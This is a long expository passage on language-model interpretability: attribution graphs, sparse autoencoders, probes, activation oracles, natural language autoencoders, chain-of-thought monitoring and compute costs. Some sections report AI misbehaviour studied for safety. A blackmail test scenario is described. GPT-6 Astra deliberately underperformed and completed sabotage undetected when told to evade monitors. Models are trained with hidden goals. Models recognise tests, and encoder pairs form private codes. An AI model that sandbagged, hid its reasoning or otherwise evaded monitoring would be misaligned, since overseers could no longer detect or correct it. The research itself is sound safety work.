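Ameisen and colleagues build a separate version of the replacement model for each prompt to match the original more closely. They measure the transcoder's error at every layer and token and add it back as a fixed correction. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at their values from the original model's run. This local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee the match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

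Freezing attention, along with some scaling factors, makes the influence of one latent on another easy to calculate. If a latent has an activation of 2 and its connection to a later latent has a weight of 0.3, it contributes 0.6. The later latent activates if all such contributions add up to more than its threshold. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the possible next tokens. It also includes "error nodes" for the corrections, which have effects but no known causes.

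The full graph can have millions of arrows, even for a short prompt. The researchers prune it by removing whatever has little influence on the output, directly or through other latents. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, a lightly pruned graph had 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87. A score of 1 would mean that no influence came from error nodes or removed parts. The researchers' usual setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70.

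People then group the remaining latents by hand. In the acronym prompt, three latents responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. The researchers treated them as one because only the word's first letter, D, mattered for the acronym. They tried to automate the grouping but found no method good enough. The result depends on their judgement about which differences between latents are relevant.

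The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of latents in that model and check whether other latents and the model's answer change as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a transcoder with 30 million latents. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

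The graph contained both steps of the first explanation. Latents for Dallas activated latents for Texas. Separately, latents for the word "capital" activated a group that the researchers labelled "say a capital" because it makes the names of capitals more likely. The Texas and "say a capital" groups together activated a "say Austin" group, which raised the probability of the right answer. The researchers also found some shortcut reasoning.

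The researchers then suppressed one group of latents at a time in Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas latents weakened the Texas latents but hardly affected the "say a capital" latents, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" latents weakened the "say a capital" latents and left the Texas latents largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" latents directly, the model continued with words that weren't capitals.

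In the most telling test, the researchers ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which latents represented California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain this result, because Dallas was still in the prompt. Similar swaps worked with places that are not American states, although some needed a stronger intervention.

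Some of these checks are weaker than they look because the researchers hold part of the model fixed during an intervention, so certain changes in nearby latents are bound to agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put more weight on changes in the model's answer. Those changes can also mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case in which an intervention changed a model's answer as intended, but only by sending the signal along a route that the model does not normally use.

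That seems less likely for the Dallas prompt, because the researchers had identified the route from the graph before they intervened. Arora and colleagues also found evidence of an intermediate step when they used plain neurons to study cities and states in Llama. The test does not measure how much of Claude's confidence in "Austin" came from the two steps rather than the shortcut.

### How often the graphs work

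Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is based on their own impression, and the prompts they published are successes. They write that even in those cases, the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Studying one short prompt took hours of expert work, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025).

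The 30-million-latent transcoder had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, with an average of 235 latents active per token. The 18-layer model was easier to imitate, with an error of 11.5% and 88 active latents. But errors add up along a path. In one representative graph from the 18-layer model, latents connected 61% of the influence on the output to the prompt's tokens, and the rest started at error nodes. With ordinary transcoders, the figure for the same prompt was only 37%.

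Some failures come from the design of the method, and a larger transcoder would not fix them. Ameisen and colleagues give several examples:

| Behaviour | What the graph contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Completing "Aunt" with "Sally", a name used earlier in the text | An arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the answer | Why the model looked back at "Sally" (the word had followed "Aunt" before) |
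| Choosing 1945 in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War | Latents that copy the letter of the chosen option | How the model recognised the right option |
| Refusing a request for malware written in scrambled letters | Almost nothing but error nodes on the scrambled words | What led the model to refuse |
| Inventing facts about a person | The latents that were active | Why the latents for "can't answer" were inactive |

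Freezing attention causes the first two failures. A graph can show information moving from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. The researchers say they found many prompts for which this made the graphs essentially useless. For the last row, they had to compare prompts about known and unknown people to find out which inactive latents mattered.

The local replacement model also becomes less accurate as researchers change its activity further from the original run. One layer after a change, its response points in roughly the same direction as that of Claude or the research model, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grow quickly over later layers. The graph is better at predicting which latents affect which others, and its estimates have a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects.

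Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the sum along one path and working out the last digit along another. When the researchers suppressed the latents for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 should then have given 92, as if the model had added 6 and 6, but it answered 91. The researchers could use the graph to predict which digit would change, but not reliably what it would change to.

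### Whether latents are the right units

These tests assume that a latent corresponds to something the model uses. An SAE might instead find one of many convenient ways to divide up the activations. If so, a second SAE could divide them differently and reconstruct them equally well.

Paulo and Belrose trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same data from different random starting values and got substantially different latents, as Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data instead. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and compared their latents with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% had a close match, and with 50 million, 29% did. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed the activations nearly as well, so a low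 reconstruction error is weak evidence that another SAE would find the same latents.

Ghosh and colleagues also report findings that make this less worrying. Latents from different SAEs seem to cover similar regions of the activations overall, and the ones that change from run to run contribute little to the SAE's copy of the activations. The changes may not matter to a researcher who needs only the general region, but someone who claims to have found "the" latent for deception should check that it appears again in a second SAE.

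*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test on artificial data whose true features are known. Three of four leading types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the features. The experiment confirms that an SAE can reconstruct data fairly well from mostly wrong features, though real activations may be easier or harder to divide into features than this artificial data.

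A good label score alone cannot establish that a latent's label describes the model's reasoning, even if the label accurately describes the text. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a comparison by Heap and colleagues between SAEs trained on ordinary language models and SAEs trained on models with random parameters. In several settings, the two got similar label scores. A random network has learned nothing, but it still responds differently to different words, so a latent that picks out one word can get a good label score without revealing anything the model learned.

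The size of the SAE or transcoder also affects what counts as one unit. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into narrower cases, and larger transcoders split it further. Sometimes a specific latent also takes over part of a general one, leaving, for example, a latent for American cities except New York and Los Angeles. Grouping latents by hand partly fixes these problems, but then people choose the final units.

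### Google DeepMind's test

Even if latents are not the model's true units, they might still be useful. In March 2025, Smith and colleagues published a test of whether SAEs could help with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, another of Google's open models. They compared SAE latents with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns a weighted sum of the model's activations from labelled examples.

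The researchers expected SAEs to do well on unfamiliar requests. A probe that can use every activation might learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, and a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to do so. They used 4,046 requests for training and 3,850 from different sources for the main test. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and kept two jailbreaks out of the training set. They also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for instance by asking the model only to put the text in capitals.

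The linear probe separated harmful from harmless requests nearly perfectly, even on the unfamiliar requests. The best single latent could not separate them even in the training set. About 20 latents together could, and they also worked on new requests of the same kind. On the unfamiliar requests, though, they did distinctly worse than the probe. Training the SAE further on chat data closed about half the gap.

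Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so that it could use all the latents at once. This probe too did worse than the one trained on the original activations. The SAE must therefore have lost relevant information, and choosing better latents would not have fully solved the problem. The researchers could not tell whether the model represents harmful intent as a mixture of many concepts or as a single one that the SAE failed to learn.

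The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. Latents had helped the researchers notice accidental formatting differences, such as brackets at the end of some requests, which they removed before the final test so that the linear probe could not rely on them. The researchers nonetheless made fundamental work on SAEs a lower priority, partly because other groups had reached similar conclusions. They still thought SAEs worth keeping for exploratory work, and said they could not yet tell which flaws were fixable.

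### More comparisons with simple methods

The broadest of the other comparisons, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) by Kantamneni and colleagues, covered 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The researchers also tested conditions that might favour SAEs, including scarce data and wrong labels. SAE classifiers sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. The researchers recall in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong enough alternative method.

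SAEs have also worked poorly for controlling what models write. In a study of 500 concepts by Wu and colleagues, described by Peng and colleagues, asking the model to mention a concept worked better than turning up the matching latent. Lamsiyah and colleagues analysed a comparison of two ways to make a Llama model answer in a chosen language. Adding a direction taken straight from the model's activations scored 84.5, against 42.3 for the SAE version. The two methods acted on different layers, which may explain part of the difference.

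Choosing the SAE with the clearest labels helps only a little in controlling a model's output. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them twice, once by label score and once by how well their latents controlled the output. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.298, so roughly 65 of every 100 pairs of SAEs came in the same order in both. When they used only the latents with the strongest effects on the model's predictions, the correlation disappeared, which suggests that the readable latents and the powerful ones are largely different.

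Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about SAEs comes from treating separate claims as one. These claims are that an SAE recovers the right structure, that its latents are described accurately, that it identifies computations the model uses, and that it helps with a task. None of these implies the others. The negative results from Google DeepMind and Kantamneni are about how useful SAEs are for classification, so they don't settle whether the two-step explanation of the Dallas prompt is correct.

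### When nobody knows what to look for

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs by distinguishing tasks where researchers name a concept in advance from tasks where they need to discover concepts. The studies where SAEs lost were of the first kind, with concepts such as harmful intent or the Golden Gate Bridge. A probe can learn a named concept from examples, and a prompt can ask for it. An SAE's training uses no labels, so it can produce a list of concepts that nobody has thought of, which probes and prompts can't do.

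Their example from outside AI research is a news editor who wants to know what makes people click on headlines. An SAE trained on the headlines yields a long list of candidate concepts, such as protest, economic inequality, questions about how to do something, and cats. The editor can check which of them are associated with more clicks and then test the best candidates. The concepts are all familiar, but the editor didn't know which of them predicted clicks.

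Lindsey and colleagues' study of poetry is probably the most impressive example. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to continue a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". The graph showed that latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until the last word and then choose something that rhymed.

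When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the latent for "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they activated a latent for "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The same change had no effect at any other token. A researcher could have trained a probe to look for planned rhymes, but only after suspecting that the model planned them and guessing where it did so. They found such latents in about half of the poems they examined, so either the model doesn't always plan or the transcoder often fails to capture the plan.

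Discovery doesn't always require an SAE, though. Google DeepMind's researchers used latents to find the stray brackets in their data, but Kantamneni and colleagues got similar results with simpler methods when they looked for accidental patterns and poor-quality data. The defence of SAEs as discovery tools is strongest where the alternatives need a starting guess, as with the rhymes.

Searching for unknowns is also harder to check than classification, where researchers can count errors against known answers. Nobody has a list of everything that an SAE or a graph should have found. That matters most when researchers are looking for hidden goals or deception. Lindsey and coauthors found signs of a hidden goal in a version of Claude that colleagues had deliberately trained to have one. But they warn that failing to find a problem in another model would be only weak evidence of safety, since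 their method could easily have missed it.

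## Cheaper ways to read a model: probes, generated descriptions and written reasoning

Attribution graphs take hours of expert work, but people often need only the answer to a narrow question, such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model represents its input as a likely test. Some quicker methods address these questions without tracing the computation. A linear probe computes a score for one property from the model's activations, and other tools generate text from them. Reading the reasoning that many language models write before they answer takes the fewest resources and requires no access to activations.

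### Linear probes

Researchers train a linear probe, which is a small classifier, on labelled examples. If x is the list of activations at some layer, the probe computes

p = σ(w · x + b)

The probe multiplies each activation by its weight in w, adds up the results and adds a constant, b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts this total, z, to a number p between 0 and 1. For example, with activations of 1.5 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and b = −1, the total is 1.5 and p is about 0.82. For a probe that detects harmful requests, this is an estimated 82% chance that the request is harmful. Training adjusts w and b to reduce −ln(p) on harmful examples and −ln(1 − p) on harmless ones, while the language model's weights stay fixed.

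Probes need little extra computation because they reuse activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives the example of a probe that reads 4,096 activations from each of 46 layers in a 27-billion-parameter model. The probe needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. The model needs roughly 54 billion, at the usual estimate of two operations per parameter, so the probe adds less than a thousandth of a percent to the computation.

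Probes can also compete with much larger monitors. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports preliminary tests in which activation probes detected harmful prompts better than three general-purpose language models did. The linear probe had 5,377 parameters, while two of the language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are roughly estimated to have 8 billion each. Those were small language models even in 2025, and a stronger one might have outperformed the probes.

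A developer can also combine a probe with a language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses a probe to classify the clear cases and passes those with middling scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

A probe detects only what its training labels mark, and it may fail on inputs unlike its training examples. Even a perfectly accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. Suppose one activation records whether a text is in French, and no later layer reads that activation. A probe would detect French every time, but changing the activation would not affect the model's output. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations that carry it and check whether the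 output changes.

### Words the model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran many experiments of this kind on Anthropic's Claude models. They looked for representations that a model could put into words, and then tested whether it also used them to reason. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, rests on one matrix for each layer ℓ:

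J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final)/∂h(ℓ)

h(ℓ) is the activation, or list of numbers, that layer ℓ passes on at one token, and h(final) is the activation at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in h(ℓ) would alter h(final). Averaging over 1,000 prompts leaves the effects that hold in general. The researchers multiply an activation by J(ℓ) and apply the model's usual final step, which gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

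Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Each word has its own direction in the activations, and when the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, with replacements chosen at random, the swap produced the answer that fit the replacement 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

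The researchers then found directions for whole concepts without using the lens. They split each direction into a part built from a few word directions and a remainder, and swapped the two parts separately. In one task, the model selected an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it, and in the other it answered two-step questions.

| What the researchers exchanged | Naming task: replacement among the model's five likeliest answers | Two-step questions: answer changed to match the replacement |
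|---|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept built from word directions | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |

The part built from word directions accounted for only 6–7% of the concept's variance in the naming task and typically 10–15% in the two-step questions, but it produced most of the effect. When the researchers stopped the remainder from reactivating the word directions, the remainder's effect fell from 28% to 6%. The concept directions in the two-step questions were a simple kind of probe, so most of what a probe detects may have little influence on the answer.

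The lens can also detect information that the model isn't using for its current task. When the model read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the researchers asked the model to do. After they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages.

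Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious access in people, but they take no position on whether the models have experiences. They acknowledge that the lens in its basic form covers only single-token concepts, and that it gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In a broader test with countries, months, animals and numbers, swapping words gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change.

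### Training models to describe activations

A list of single words is a crude description, so other researchers train language models to describe activations in sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train a copy of the target model, called the oracle, to answer questions about the target's activations. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, where the software adds the activations, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"

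Training uses questions whose answers are already known. The training set had about a million examples. Some asked about instructions the target model had received, and others asked yes-or-no questions about a text. A third group asked for the tokens just before or after the activations, and researchers can produce examples of this kind from any text without labels.

The researchers tested the oracle on facts it could not find in the text, using 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B, each trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, with models that followed hidden instructions, it was right 59% of the time against 52%. On three of four tasks, it matched or beat every other method, including those that work only by questioning the model.

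The wording of a question put to an oracle can also suggest an answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained oracles on a single narrow dataset and found that simple rewording of the questions shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10%. One oracle gave a made-up reason about memorable brand names when asked why a model had answered a request about electronic locks as it did. Oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), so an oracle's failure to mention a concept does not prove that the concept is absent.

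Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a method that needs neither questions nor known answers. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a written description z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to rebuild h. Training reduces the squared error

‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and the training program rewards those that lead to a closer reconstruction. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. Before this stage, both models train on summaries of text by Claude Opus 4.5, because some early runs without such a start drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

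The signal rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, whether or not it is true. The method has still led to real discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the model had inferred that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

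### Checking the descriptions

Researchers can check some claims in a description against the target model's input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a second language model and found that a substantial share of the claims were false. This share stayed about the same throughout training. In one example, the verbalizer's description of a passage about Korean historical records gave the correct subject but contained a false claim that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true.

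The two models could also develop a private code, using wording that helps the reconstructor but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. But *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that such codes consistently developed in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the ground truth. Reconstruction there depended on false statements, so a good reconstruction score does not guarantee an accurate description.

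*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar autoencoder by Chalnev that had the same weakness. Its descriptions were distinctive enough to pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested what the descriptions add to the original text. They had Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, predict a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. The model was usually more accurate when it was given descriptions of its own activations than when it was given the text, so the autoencoder had brought out information in the activations that the model could not readily use in its answers. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better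 from the text alone, so someone who wanted only the answer could have used a stronger model instead.

Bazzani and Mossing also reduced the number of false claims by adding a judge that rewarded true statements and penalised false ones in the last 50 rounds of training. Using the judge from the start made the descriptions vague. All their test scores rose in the first 100 rounds, but some later fell even as reconstruction continued to improve.

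### Reading the chain of thought

An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so using it on every token of a long transcript is impractical. A model's chain of thought is already in words, and a person or another language model can monitor it as the model works.

There is good reason to expect this text to be informative. The model has a limited number of layers to work out each token, but it can write down an intermediate result and use it for later tokens. This lets it solve problems that it could not solve in a single pass. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence of this when they removed the strongest word directions from Sonnet 4.5's activations. The model's score on a set of maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The written steps seem to have replaced some of the reasoning the model would otherwise have done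 internally.

Written reasoning can also reveal things that other methods miss. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model is given information that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the scenario as a test. The model's text showed such signs more often than the autoencoder's descriptions did, probably because the researchers generated descriptions for only 50 randomly chosen tokens from each long response.

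On most of the other tests, the model's text gave less evidence of awareness. The descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. For comparison, they indicated the same in 4% of ordinary coding sessions. Nobody can observe what the model believed, so these figures depend on the autoencoder being roughly right. As a check, the researchers made the prompts of 11 tests more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

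A chain of thought can be unfaithful even when it contains correct reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Opus 4.6 repeatedly calculated the answer to a problem as 24 but kept giving 48. They had suspected that the model had memorised wrong answers to some maths problems. A monitor could read the whole calculation without learning where the 48 came from.

### GPT-6 Astra

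In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information.

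Monitoring a model's written reasoning can fail if the model leaves out the thoughts that matter, or if it can do the task without writing much. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests the problem may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of control over its chain of thought, up from 16.1% for Sol.

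OpenAI stresses that these findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also says that Astra behaves better overall, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. That is reassuring only if the flags did not depend much on reading the chain of thought, because a model that is harder to monitor might get fewer flags.

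Future model designs could make the problem worse. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes concern about Astra's looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. This lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

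### Useful tools or full understanding?

OpenAI concludes that developers also need auditing methods that do not rely on the chain of thought. Researchers disagree about how to choose these methods. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Nanda and colleagues in December 2025, explains why their team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks. They now choose problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measure their progress on a proxy task, a smaller problem with results they can check. They recommend trying prompting, probing and reading the chain of thought first, and developing new methods only after those fail.

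The team's own experience supports this advice, since a linear probe had detected harmful requests better than SAEs. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) adds an example from Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises tests, where adding a direction to the model's activations was more effective than more complex methods.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that such competitions favour methods that score well over methods that produce understanding. It criticises natural language autoencoders because nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the description may be false. A reader commenting on Nanda and colleagues' post argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. That is true, but the curious people we remember are the ones who succeeded. Nanda and colleagues also leave room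 for curiosity, provided that researchers set a time limit and eventually test their ideas on a task.

A more serious problem is that success on a proxy task may not carry over to ordinary use. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether three tools that read activations helped to predict how editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None did better than reading the transcript alone, although similar tools had clearly helped with models that researchers had trained to behave oddly in some narrow way. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly stated a causal link in only 0.6% of cases. Knowing the mechanism should help with this kind of prediction, but mechanistic methods would have to pass the same test.

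For now, researchers can find an explanation with a method that takes few resources and check it with a mechanistic one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used both to study why Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had already computed 491 before it used the calculator. An attribution graph supported this explanation. Latents for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the question, and they influenced its answer more than the calculator's result did.

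## What interpreting a finished model costs in compute, storage and expert time

A linear probe adds almost nothing to the compute needed to run a model. An attribution graph requires far more resources, because researchers first have to train a transcoder with millions of latents. They run the model on a large amount of text, store its activations, train SAEs or transcoders on them, and label the latents. They do this once per model, and others can reuse the results. Each prompt then takes additional compute to build its graph and a person's time to interpret it.

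### Running the model and training an SAE

The two main computing costs are easy to estimate. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training a network takes about six, because training also needs a backward pass. An SAE with M latents, trained on activations of d numbers each, has about dM parameters in its encoder and as many in its decoder. So for each token of text, with a model of N parameters:

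collecting activations = 2N operations

training one SAE = 6 × 2dM = 12dM operations

Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion parameters, and its layers pass on 3,584 numbers per token. Running it takes about 18 billion operations per token, while training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 131,072 latents on its activations takes 5.6 billion. Anyone who trains a single SAE therefore uses more compute to run the model than to train the SAE. But one run of the model can supply activations for every layer. A researcher who trains SAEs at three places in each of the model's 42 layers trains 126 in total, which takes about 710 billion operations per token, or 40 times as many as running the model.

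A small study can be cheap. Wang and colleagues trained 30 SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 9B in about 60 hours, using two Nvidia A800 GPUs. Each SAE had about 16,000 latents and was trained on about 500 million tokens. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, training all 30 would cost about $240.

Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, is at the high end of compute use. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report that it contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, or more than 2,000 SAEs if versions with different sparsity are counted separately. Each SAE was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. By the usual estimate for GPT-3, that is about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, or about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B.

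### Storing the activations

Activations take up far more space than the text that produced them. At 32-bit precision, one token's activations at one place in Gemma 2 9B fill about 14 kilobytes. Activations for eight billion tokens at that place fill about 100 tebibytes (TiB), and Lieberum and colleagues needed about 17 pebibytes (PiB) to cover every place in the 2B and 9B models. The whole project stored about 20 PiB, or 22.5 million gigabytes.

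Lieberum and colleagues stored so many activations because generating them again would have cost more. They calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the model over the text again. Storage also let them retrain an SAE with different settings whenever they wanted. Storage is a worse choice for someone with little disk space or who knows the right settings in advance. The disks must also be fast, since training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed requires reading more than a gibibyte per second. The team built shared servers so that several training jobs could use the same data.

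The successor project covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, including versions trained for chat. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as its predecessor, and training over a trillion parameters, about 37 times as many as the largest of the five models has.

### Why connecting the layers costs so much

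Much of the extra difficulty came from dictionaries that cover several layers at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent in the first layer needs a separate decoder for that layer and for every later one. A model with L layers therefore needs

L + (L − 1) + … + 1 = L(L + 1)/2

sets of decoders. For the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B that makes 903, where ordinary transcoders would need 42. A model with 84 layers would need 3,570, about four times as many. If the number of latents per layer stays the same, the parameters and the training compute therefore grow roughly with the square of the number of layers.

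Ameisen and colleagues estimated what this would mean for two open models:

| Model | Latents | Training tokens | Training compute | Time on Nvidia H100 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 210 GPU-hours |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3,844 GPU-hours |

The GPU-hour figures are calculated for chips running at half their maximum speed. At six operations per parameter per token, the larger estimate implies a transcoder with about 380 billion parameters, roughly 40 times as many as the model it describes.

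Anthropic's transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku was bigger, with 30 million latents, and was trained on about 16 billion tokens. If Haiku matched Gemma 2 9B in the number and width of its layers, training the transcoder would have taken about 120,000 H100-hours. Anthropic has not published Haiku's dimensions, so the real figure could be several times higher or lower.

Most of this arithmetic is avoidable. Only a small fraction of latents are active on any token, but an ordinary matrix multiplication also multiplies the directions of all the inactive ones by zero. A sparse kernel is GPU code that looks up and adds together only the directions of the active latents. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) used such kernels to make the number of operations grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square.

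Ameisen and colleagues had not used sparse kernels, but they calculated that the kernels could in principle divide the compute by up to half the number of layers. For Gemma 2 9B, the largest saving would reduce 3,844 H100-hours to about 180. The actual saving would probably be smaller, because moving data between GPUs would then be more likely to slow the training. In tests by Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, looking up directions one at a time was faster than ordinary multiplication only when fewer than about 20 to 100 latents were active, depending on the size of the transcoder. Their software therefore starts with ordinary multiplication and switches to lookups once training has made the latents sparse enough.

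Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, which still have to fit in memory. McDougall and colleagues split the parameters across many chips and started training from finished single-layer SAEs and transcoders to save time. Even so, they released cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, they released a related type of dictionary that covers only four layers.

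Academic groups can now train transcoders at the lower end of this range. Draye and colleagues trained one for Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta, in 17 hours on eight H100s. The transcoder had 65,536 latents in each of 16 layers. They also report compressing the stored activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4, which introduced a 12.5% error in the stored values.

A cross-layer design can be worth the extra resources it requires. Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, cross-layer transcoders did as well as ordinary ones on some measures and better on others, because they needed fewer latents. Researchers without the resources to train either kind can build graphs from the model's own neurons, which need no further training. Arora and colleagues' results on subject-verb agreement suggest that they would lose little by doing this for some behaviours.

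### Scaling up to a frontier model
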